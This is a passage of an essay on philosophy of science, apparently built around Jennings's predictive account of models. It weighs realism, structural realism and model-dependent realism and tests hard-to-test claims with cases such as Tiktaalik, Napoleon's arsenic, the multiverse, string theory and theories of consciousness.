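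Jennings takes this history to show that a model's predictions, not its picture of reality, are its "only important, enduring property". Predictions outlast pictures partly because of how scientists choose between models. They would not rank a new model above an old one if it lost most of the old one's correct predictions, but they do not require it to keep the old picture. Jennings acknowledges that a new model may still lose some of its predecessor's successes.

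Pictures of reality also survive more often than Jennings suggests. Planets remained when Copernicus's model replaced Ptolemy's, and molecules and disease-causing germs remained when quantum mechanics replaced classical mechanics. His discarded examples, such as caloric, the ether and action at a distance, mostly come from the deepest level of physics. They justify caution about whether the entities in current theories of particles and space-time exist, but give little reason to doubt that bacteria do.

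### Keeping the equations

In 1989 John Worrall, who later wrote about the periodic table with Scerri, proposed a compromise called structural realism. Successful theories, in his view, are roughly right about the structure of the world, meaning the relations that their equations express. They may be quite wrong about the things that stand in those relations. Worrall's main example was Fresnel's theory of light. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface of a piece of glass, Fresnel worked out that the share reflected is

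[sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)]²

Here i is the angle of the incoming ray and r is the angle of the bent ray inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. A ray that strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees bends to about 28.1 degrees, so the glass reflects about 9.2 percent of it. Fresnel derived the formula by thinking about vibrations in an elastic ether. Physicists later derived the same formula from Maxwell's electric and magnetic fields and kept it after giving up the ether.

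A structural realist can accept both of the main arguments. Fresnel's success was no miracle, because he had the relations right. The later rejection of the ether is not a problem for this view, since nobody had to believe in the ether. Duhem's hope for a natural classification was similar. Jennings comes close to this view when he says that the lasting part of quantum mechanics is its mathematics. In support, he quotes Poincaré, who called the harmony expressed by mathematical laws "the sole objective reality".

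But few equations survive as neatly as Fresnel's. Newton's law of gravity survives in general relativity only as an approximation for weak gravity and slow bodies, and the two theories describe very different structures. The English mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty in 1928. Any ten people can be put in order somehow, so saying that some relation puts these ten in order tells us only that there are ten of them. A structural realist who wants to say more has to specify the relation, for example that each person is taller than the next, and that is already a claim about what the people are like. So it is hard to maintain a position between believing only the predictions and believing something about the things themselves.

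### Which truths does a prediction need?

Jennings's reliance on prediction does not free him from believing some models. He holds that observations get their meaning from models, so checking a prediction means relying on one. Suppose a forecaster predicts a temperature of 12 degrees and a thermometer reads 12. The forecast succeeded only if the height of the liquid in the tube indicates the air temperature. A cautious forecaster could predict only that the liquid will reach the mark labeled 12, but liquids, tubes and marks are also things that exist outside the mind. To avoid assuming that such things exist, the forecaster would have to predict only sensory impressions, as Jennings's definition of an observation suggests. But nobody could do science with impressions alone, because researchers in two laboratories can compare thermometers but not impressions, and Jennings requires that others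 be able to reproduce a result.

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson went further, in a passage that Peebles quotes, suggesting that the language in which people state facts may shape the facts. Even so, not every test is circular. People built the thermometer without using the weather model, so its reading can still contradict the forecast. But, as Duhem argued, a test always takes something else for granted. Jennings can say that he holds all these models tentatively, including the one in which thermometers exist, but he still believes them to some degree, and his ranking depends on that belief.

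The definition also refers to truth indirectly, because it refers to reliable predictions. If a model predicts that the next street is Yew Street, the prediction is correct only if it is true that the next street is Yew Street. Jennings claims only to avoid the question of what truth is, and the deflationary view of truth gives him a good defense. On that view, to say it is true that the street is Yew Street is just to say that the street is Yew Street. Someone who uses "true" in this way needs no theory of its nature. But the defense does not let Jennings limit himself to observations, because the word works the same way in "it is true that electrons exist".

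### Einstein and Bohr on the quantum world

Jennings applies his standard to a famous argument about reality. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen (EPR) described two particles that interact and then fly apart. A physicist can measure either the position or the momentum of the first particle and then predict the same property of the second with certainty. EPR assumed that neither measurement disturbs the second particle, and concluded that it must have had a definite position and a definite momentum all along. Quantum mechanics has no description of a particle with both, so they called the theory incomplete.

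"Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?" (1935) opens with the questions of whether a theory is correct and whether its description is complete. Jennings objects that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen judged quantum mechanics by the concept of reality found in classical mechanics. He would replace both questions with the question of how much predictive power the model has. By that standard, quantum mechanics does extremely well, and the paper's argument loses most of its force. He also sees the paper as a product of nineteenth-century thinking, written more than 25 years before Popper's work, but Popper had already published his theory of falsification in German in 1934.

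Asking only about predictive power can exclude useful questions. Someone who did so in 1935 would have had no reason to write the EPR paper, because quantum mechanics was already predicting very well. But the paper introduced what physicists now call entanglement, and Bell's later theorem, which led to new experiments, began as an analysis of the EPR argument.

Jennings also quotes Bohr in support: "There is no quantum world. There is only an abstract physical description." The words come from Bohr's assistant Aage Petersen, who published them in 1963, the year after Bohr's death, so Bohr may not have put it quite that way. They also don't suit someone who wants to avoid questions about what exists, because denying that there is a quantum world takes a side. Bohr's next thought, that physics concerns "what we can say about nature", suits Jennings much better.

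### Hawking and Mlodinow's goldfish

The physicists Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow proposed a more radical view, model-dependent realism, in their 2010 book *The Grand Design*. They imagine a goldfish in a bowl with curved sides. An object moving in a straight line outside appears to the fish to follow a curve, but the fish could still work out laws that predict the object's motion. Hawking and Mlodinow say people can't know that their own picture is more real than the fish's. They think it makes no sense to ask what is real apart from a model. In their view, if two models agree with the same observations, neither is more real, and people can use whichever is more convenient.

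Jennings agrees with Hawking and Mlodinow about convenience, pointing out that under general relativity, physicists can write the laws of motion with either the Earth or the Sun at rest. He would also rank the fish's laws below simpler ones that predict equally well. But he calls a model an image, which implies that it represents something beyond itself. Hawking and Mlodinow hold that there is nothing beyond the models that anyone could meaningfully compare them with.

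The difference matters when models conflict. In Bohm's theory a particle always has a definite position, and in most other versions of quantum mechanics it does not. Van Fraassen would say that at most one of these claims is true and that science doesn't need to find out which. Jennings would leave both claims out. Hawking and Mlodinow would have to accept each as real within its own model, so they would still be making a claim about reality, and an unusual one. Beebe and Dellsén (2020), in *Scientific Realism in the Wild*, describe model-dependent realism as very similar to van Fraassen's view, but van Fraassen does not make reality depend on a model.

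### What philosophers and scientists believe

Most philosophers who answered a 2020 survey were realists, but they agreed much less about what truth is. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, 23 percent of those invited. Of those who answered the question about science, 72 percent accepted or leaned toward scientific realism and 15 percent toward anti-realism. Almost 80 percent accepted an external world that people can know about. On truth, about 51 percent favored the view that a true statement corresponds to the facts, 25 percent the deflationary view, and 10 percent a view that ties truth to what people could know or justify. Jennings therefore has a better reason to avoid defining truth than to avoid saying whether a real world exists.

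A large majority for "realism" may also hide disagreement about what the word means. In *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms* (2026), Norton complains that competing versions of realism have multiplied to the point of disarray.

Beebe and Dellsén surveyed 1,798 researchers, most of them scientists, in 2016 and 2017. They asked how far the researchers agreed with various statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average answers from four of the eight groups were:

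| Statement, shortened | Physics | Biology | Anthropology | History and philosophy of science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most successful theories are at least approximately true | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy about an underlying reality best explains their success | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Past mistakes should make people skeptical of current theories | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Scientists can do their daily work without believing that theories are literally correct | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
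| People should judge theories by their usefulness, not their accuracy about an underlying reality | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Beebe and Dellsén report the last two on a reversed scale. Physicists mostly believe that their best theories are roughly true, but they also mostly believe that they could do their work without thinking so. They are almost exactly neutral on the last statement, which is close to Jennings's view.

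Beebe and Dellsén conclude that van Fraassen's kind of anti-realism is popular among scientists. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because a realist can easily agree with the fourth statement. A pilot could fly a plane without believing the theory of lift, and the theory might still be true. The answers do support Jennings's more modest claim that scientists can build and test models before they settle what is real.

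Physicists also differ in ways that averages don't show. Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber (2024), in *Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism*, asked 384 physicists to rate 30 statements and sorted the physicists into five groups by their answers. Three groups held some form of realism, one was instrumentalist, and one was undecided or inconsistent. Realists were slightly more likely to want a particle collider bigger than the Large Hadron Collider, so physicists' beliefs about reality may have some influence on which observations they want funded.

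The most puzzling result is that the fields most inclined toward realism overall were also the most skeptical about the unobservable things in their own theories. Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026) report this in *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*, based on a survey of 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists. Researchers in these fields may trust the equations more than the things the equations are supposed to describe, as Worrall recommended. Another possible reason is that "unobservable" suggests something speculative to physicists, who would say that detectors observe electrons every day.

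## What does the definition say about claims that are hard to test?

Jennings puts no limit on what a model may be about, so long as it predicts future observations. How hard a claim is to test therefore depends on how much reasoning lies between the claim and something people can observe. Physicists can check claims about electrons with a detector, but scientists also make claims about the Devonian period, other universes and other people's headaches, which nobody can observe directly.

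### Looking for a fossil in the right rocks

Henry Gee, an editor of *Nature*, wrote in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". Cleland (2001) quotes and rejects this claim in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*. Jennings also rejects it, and his best counterexample is the fossil *Tiktaalik*.

Paleontologists had fossils of fish with a few features of land animals, and of early four-legged animals from younger rocks. A team that included Neil Shubin and Edward Daeschler wanted to find an animal in between. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, they looked for rocks that had formed in fresh water about 380 million years ago and that other fossil hunters had not yet explored. Shubin told The Chicago Maroon that the idea came from an undergraduate geology textbook. They chose Ellesmere Island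 in the Canadian Arctic, and after several years, including two unsuccessful seasons, they found an animal with the scales and fin rays of a fish. It also had a neck that could move separately from its shoulders, a working wrist joint, and broad overlapping ribs that would have helped support its body out of water.

An unsuccessful search would have shown very little. Suppose that evolution, combined with what geologists knew about the rocks, gave the team a 20 percent chance of finding such an animal. A rival model with no intermediate animals might give a chance of 0.1 percent, to allow for a misidentified fish. The likelihood ratios are then

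fossil found: 0.2 / 0.001 = 200 to 1 for evolution

nothing found: 0.999 / 0.8 ≈ 1.25 to 1 for the rival

This imbalance is legitimate, because a search that will probably fail even if the model is right is only weak evidence against the model when it fails. But that evidence accumulates, and ten such searches without a fossil would favor the rival by about 9 to 1.

The successful prediction supported several assumptions together, including the methods geologists use to date rocks, as KQED points out. One of those assumptions, about when four-legged animals first appeared, now looks doubtful. In 2010 other paleontologists described what seem to be footprints of four-legged animals in Polish rocks about 10 million years older than the oldest known fish of *Tiktaalik*'s type. If they are right (some researchers suspect that fish made the marks), four-legged animals appeared before the period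 in which Shubin's team was looking for their forerunners. The team still correctly predicted that the rocks would contain an intermediate fish, but that fish would be a late survivor of its group.

### How much arsenic was normal?

Jennings intended the test for arsenic in Napoleon's hair to show whether poisoning was a more likely cause of death than stomach cancer, the official cause. He expected a low arsenic level if Napoleon died of cancer, so a high level would make poisoning the more likely cause.

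In 2001, French forensic experts found about 40 times as much arsenic in Napoleon's hair as in modern hair. Physics World's *Napoleon not murdered, say physicists* describes a later Italian study that tested his hair from his childhood in Corsica, his exile on Elba in 1814, and the day he died on St Helena in 1821 and the day after. The researchers also tested hair from his first wife, Josephine, and from his son. They put each hair in a small nuclear reactor, where neutrons made some of the arsenic radioactive, and measured the gamma rays it gave off. All the old hair contained around ten parts per million of arsenic, about 100 times as much as the hair of people living today.

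Suppose a poisoned man has a 90 percent chance of having that much arsenic in his hair. If only 1 percent of people who were not poisoned had as much, the hair would favor poisoning by 90 to 1. If 90 percent of them had as much, it would favor neither model. The case for poisoning depended almost entirely on the false auxiliary assumption that an unpoisoned man of 1821 would have as little arsenic in his hair as a modern person.

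CERN Courier's *Particle physics proves that arsenic didn’t kill Napoleon* (2008) reports no significant increase in arsenic toward the end of his life, though according to iItaly's *Napoleon not Poisoned, Italians Researchers Say*, the study found more arsenic in Napoleon's hair from later in life than in his hair from boyhood. The toxicologist Angelo Santagostino attributed this to mild, long-term exposure on St Helena, where green wallpaper dye was one possible source. A poisoner might still have given Napoleon a little arsenic, but his hair is no longer much evidence of that.

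### Evidence that nobody predicted

In both cases, someone worked out what to look for and then looked. Cleland (2011) argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that historical scientists usually work differently. They collect puzzling traces, think of several causes that would explain them, and search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one cause explains better than the others do. If this is right, Jennings's definition misdescribes much of geology and paleontology.

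Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the thin layer of clay where dinosaur fossils stop had taken to form. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteorite dust supplies at a steady rate. They expected very little and found 30 times as much as in the limestone above and below. In 1980 they proposed that a huge meteorite had hit the Earth. Volcanoes can also bring up iridium from deep underground, but researchers later found quartz grains in the clay with crossed sets of fractures, which at that time were known only from the sites of nuclear explosions and meteorite craters.

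Nobody had predicted the iridium. Cleland thinks nobody could have, even knowing of the impact, because some meteorites contain little iridium and geological processes might have scattered it. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, replies that predictions can be probabilistic. High iridium is much more likely after an impact than after a worldwide disease, so in this looser sense the impact model predicts it and the disease model does not.

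Cleland and Turner also disagree about the ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals. If the impact killed them, their fossils should continue right up to the clay. The paleontologist Peter Ward found that the fossils stopped about ten meters below the clay on the Spanish coast but reached it farther north, in France. Cleland considers the prediction too vague to matter much, since it meant only that rocks with ammonites right up to the clay probably exist somewhere. Turner answers that even vague predictions are evidence when they succeed, and that nobody could have adjusted the impact model to fit the French fossils before Ward found them.

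Turner's argument is stronger, because the ammonites show the same imbalance as *Tiktaalik*. Gaps in the fossil record are common, so the gap in Spain was only weak evidence against the model. But Cleland is right that the iridium persuaded people even though it was found before anyone had made a prediction. This is another reason for Jennings to count every observation that can distinguish between rival models, regardless of when it was made.

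Cleland also explains why the past is often easier to investigate than Gee thought. An eruption leaves ash, pumice, lava and gas, and a geologist needs only a small part of this to know that it happened. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because so many conditions could prevent it. Likewise, a burglar could avoid leaving any footprints or fingerprints by staying at home, but after a break-in has to remove each one separately. The philosopher David Lewis called this pattern the asymmetry of overdetermination. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining traces will settle a particular question. For example, arsenic survived in Napoleon's hair for almost two centuries, but it fitted both accounts of his death.

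### Universes beyond the horizon

Light has had only a limited time to travel since the big bang, so astronomers can see only part of space. Some cosmologists think conditions are very different in regions farther away, perhaps with different particles and forces. They call all the regions together a multiverse.

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, warned that physicists who accept hard-to-test ideas without testing them put the scientific method at risk and make it easier for pseudoscientists to demand the same treatment. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If nothing would, they argued, the theory is not scientific. They also suggested that journals could classify such work as mathematics.

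In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) replies that physicists should judge the multiverse as part of a larger model. In one popular version, bubbles form in extremely fast-expanding space, each with its own local physics. If bubbles form often enough, another one should have bumped into ours and left circular marks in the background radiation from the big bang. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to set an upper limit on how often bubbles can form. If bubbles form less often than that limit, there may be no marks to see. Carroll thinks it would be odd to call the same idea scientific if bubbles form at one rate and unscientific if they form at another.

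Carroll's other example is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Physicists would naively expect a value about 10¹²⁰ times larger than the observed one. A large positive value would prevent galaxies from forming, and a large negative one would make the universe collapse early. In 1987 Steven Weinberg reasoned that if the value varies across a multiverse, people must live where it is small enough for galaxies to form, but have no reason to expect it to be much smaller than that. It should therefore be nonzero and near the limits that astronomers had already set. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which a small positive value would explain.

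Carroll treats this as ordinary evidence. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Theory | Probability before 1998 | Chance of a nonzero value near the limits | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some mechanism makes the constant exactly zero | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Some mechanism makes it small but not zero | 20% | 0.3 | 55% |
| It varies across a multiverse | 10% | 0.5 | 45% |

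The multiverse becomes much more probable, but mostly because the leading explanation has been ruled out. Its probability relative to the remaining rival rises only by a factor of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. Physicists who had refused to consider the multiverse would now be certain of a mechanism that nobody has found.

This is awkward for Jennings, who dismisses the anthropic principle, the idea that the universe is as it is because otherwise people would not exist. He says one could just as well have a principle about grass, and that neither predicts anything. That is true of the principle alone, but Weinberg combined it with a claim about how the constant varies, and together they yielded a prediction about a measurement astronomers had not yet made.

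It is harder to say whether the other regions contributed to the prediction. If there were only one universe and its constant took a random value, anyone alive to measure it should still expect it to be about as large as it can be without preventing galaxies from forming. Carroll accepts that the measured value is probably about as likely on this theory as in a multiverse. The other regions help explain only why anyone exists at all, since a single random value would almost never allow galaxies, while at least one of a vast number of values might. Philosophers disagree about whether people can use their own existence as evidence for those other regions.

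The probabilities are also a problem, because if there are infinitely many regions, the share with a given value depends on how one counts them. Half of the whole numbers are even if one lists them in the usual order, but only a third are if the order is 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. Cosmologists have proposed several ways of counting regions but have no agreed way to choose among them. Until they do, the 0.5 in the table is partly a guess. Ellis and Silk are right that supporters of a multiverse have a great deal of freedom, but they go too far when they say that it could explain the constant whatever astronomers observed, since a value that ruled out galaxies would have refuted Weinberg's reasoning.

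Someone can leave out the multiverse without claiming that space looks much the same beyond the horizon. That claim is equally hard to check, so the razor of silence removes it too.

### When nobody has found an alternative

String theorists propose that everything consists of tiny strings and membranes in a space with extra dimensions, which are curled up too small to detect. They hope to unify gravity with the other forces. Jennings calls string theory unreasonable, as quantum mechanics once was, and would accept it "if but only if" it predicts observations correctly.

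String theory has consequences that someone could observe in principle. In the comments on *What Is Science?* at Preposterous Universe, Carroll explains that if strings interact weakly, particles colliding at extremely high energies would scatter at different rates than current theory predicts. But no collider we can build comes near those energies.

A closer test is supersymmetry, which string theorists generally rely on and which gives every known kind of particle an undiscovered partner. The Large Hadron Collider has found none. Ellis and Silk complain that supporters can always say that the partners are heavier than the collider can detect. The economist Noah Smith raised the same problem in a comment at Preposterous Universe: each particular mass is testable, but the general idea can retreat forever. Carroll answered that people gradually lose interest as the remaining versions become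 more contrived. Ranking by likelihood shows why they should. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to a particle whose mass is equally likely to lie in any of ten ranges. If experiments rule out six of them, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 percent

Nobody has refuted the claim that the particle exists, but each experiment that failed to find it has ruled out some of its possible masses. If its supporters set no upper limit on the mass, however, nobody can say what share of the possibilities an experiment has removed.

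The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists can have good reason to trust string theory even without a direct test, partly because they have searched for decades for another theory that would do the same job and have not found one. Ellis and Silk summarize his other premise as "theories without alternatives tended to be viable in the past". The Higgs boson is one case that supports this premise. Physicists expected it because they had no satisfactory theory without something like it, and they found it in 2012, almost half a century after the first proposals.

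In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger published a formal version called "The No Alternatives Argument". They treat the number of possible alternatives as unknown. If there are fewer, physicists are more likely to fail to find one, and their existing theory is more likely to be right about everything observable. Given some further modest assumptions, they proved that failing to find an alternative raises the theory's probability.

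The proof doesn't say by how much. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a theory has no alternatives, in which case it is right, and a 50 percent chance that it has four, in which case all five are equally likely to be right. Its probability at the start is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 percent. Physicists then search and find nothing. If four alternatives existed, a good search might have had a 10 percent chance of missing them all, and a poor one a 90 percent chance:

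| Quality of the search | Probability that there are no alternatives | Probability that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91% | 93% |
| Poor | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53% | 62% |

After a poor search, the argument is still valid, but it adds only two percentage points. Failing to find alternatives is also evidence that the search was poor. Someone who first thought a good and a poor search equally likely should now put the chance of a poor one at 63 percent. To use the argument, Dawid therefore needs separate evidence that physicists are good at finding alternatives, which is why the record of past theories matters so much.

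That record is mixed. Ellis and Silk mention two elegant theories that were wrong, Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices and the steady-state theory of the universe. They also point out that there may be no unified theory to find, if gravity is a different sort of thing from the other forces. In the calculation above, none of the five theories would then be right. Jennings uses the phrase "proof by lack of imagination" for inferring that something must be so because nobody can think of another way. Physicists who believed in the ether also had no alternative until 1905.

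Carroll defends a weaker version of Dawid's position. He agrees that physicists can rightly change their minds without new data. For instance, physicists took an important class of theories much more seriously after Gerard 't Hooft showed in 1971 that calculations with them give finite answers. But 't Hooft had discovered something about the theories themselves, whereas Dawid's evidence is about the people looking for theories. Jennings could use that evidence to decide what to work on next, but since it isn't a successful prediction, it would give him no reason to rank string theory above a rival.

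In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Carroll objects to ruling such theories out in advance, because strings and other universes are "either real or they are not". A reply on Science 2.0 points out that critics have not refused to consider strings. Physicists have considered them for decades, with few observations to show for it. Both points are fair, but Carroll is addressing whether string theory could be true, while the reply addresses how much more effort it deserves.

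### Watching the brain see a face

No instrument lets one person observe another's experience, so researchers can record only what people say and do, and what happens in their brains. In April 2025, *Nature* published an experiment in which a group of laboratories, the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness this way.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi and his colleagues expect the brain regions that matter most for consciousness to be at the back.

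Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners, sensors for the brain's magnetic fields and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

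| Prediction | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Areas at the back respond for as long as the picture is visible | Integrated information | Confirmed |
| Areas at the back stay synchronized with one another during that time | Integrated information | Not found |
| The prefrontal cortex carries information about what people see | Global workspace | Partly confirmed: the kind of picture, but not which way it faced |
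| The prefrontal cortex becomes active again when the picture disappears | Global workspace | Mostly not found |

Neither side had to give up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory could say that the electrodes were too sparse to detect the synchronization, and supporters of the workspace theory could say that participants paid no attention to the moment a picture vanished. Both replies question auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described, and new experiments can test those assumptions. A more serious limit is that participants saw every picture clearly. The researchers compared conscious experiences with each other, not with unconscious perception, so even if every prediction of one theory had succeeded, the experiment would not have shown what makes perception conscious.

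In September 2023, after the first results of an experiment on integrated information theory became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They objected that journalists presented it as a leading theory, and that the experiment had tested claims with little connection to its core. The theory also implies that a suitable grid of simple electronic switches would be conscious even while doing nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers agreed that the theory has many problems, but compared calling it pseudoscience to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. Critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

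The letter's best point is that the predictions tested do not depend on the theory's central claim, that consciousness is integrated information. The researchers did not calculate Φ for anyone's brain, which would take an impossible amount of computing. Someone could expect synchronized activity at the back of the brain without believing the central claim, so the failure to find it is only weak evidence against that claim, just as finding it would have been only weak support.

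Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that any network with feedback loops can, in principle, be replaced by a larger one without loops that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. According to integrated information theory, the first network may be conscious, but the second has a Φ of zero and is not. Both would give the same answers to every question about their experience, so no test based on those answers could show that the theory is right about either.

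Supporters can reply that they can first test the theory on people, whose reports nearly everyone trusts, and then apply it to strange networks and other cases where reports are no help. Carroll defends claims about regions beyond the horizon in the same way, and both arguments have the same weakness. Success with people supports the claim about the switches only if the successful predictions came from Φ itself rather than a looser idea about busy brain areas.

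Jennings uses "pseudoscience" for models based on careless observations, which is a poor description of this experiment. The researchers published their predictions beforehand, used three kinds of measurement and let the theory's opponents help design the test. The experiment was more careful than most work in the field. By his standards, the claim that consciousness is Φ is an assumption whose inclusion in the model is not yet justified.

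### The color of a dinosaur

Jennings's definition suggests four questions about a doubtful claim: what people would observe if it were true, what its rivals predict, which part of it makes the predictions, and which of the competing claims the evidence cannot rank. The answers can change. For most of the history of paleontology, nobody could find out what color a dinosaur was, so nobody could show that an artist who painted one green or purple was wrong.

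Some fossil feathers contain microscopic rounded bodies, which paleontologists had taken for bacteria that fed on the decaying feathers. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues proposed that they were melanosomes, the packets of pigment that color the feathers of living birds. The bacteria model predicts that the bodies should appear in both the light and dark bands of a striped feather, while the melanosome model predicts them only in the dark bands. The researchers examined a striped fossil feather from Brazil and found the bodies only in the dark bands.

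In living birds, long melanosomes usually go with black or gray feathers, and round ones with reddish brown. By 2010 researchers had used this pattern to infer the colors of several feathered dinosaurs, including *Sinosauropteryx*, whose tail they concluded had reddish-brown and white stripes. The inference assumes that melanosome shape matched color in dinosaurs as it does in birds, so anyone who doubts the stripes knows which assumption to question. Other pigments, including those behind many bright yellows, don't form melanosomes, so the method can't show whether a dinosaur had yellow patches made by those pigments.

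Claims about those patches can't be tested now, just as claims about the stripes couldn't be tested in 1990. A paleontologist in 1990 would have been right to leave the tail's color out of the model, but had no grounds for saying that the tail wasn't striped. If *Sinosauropteryx* had a striped tail, the claim that it did was true even when nobody could test it.
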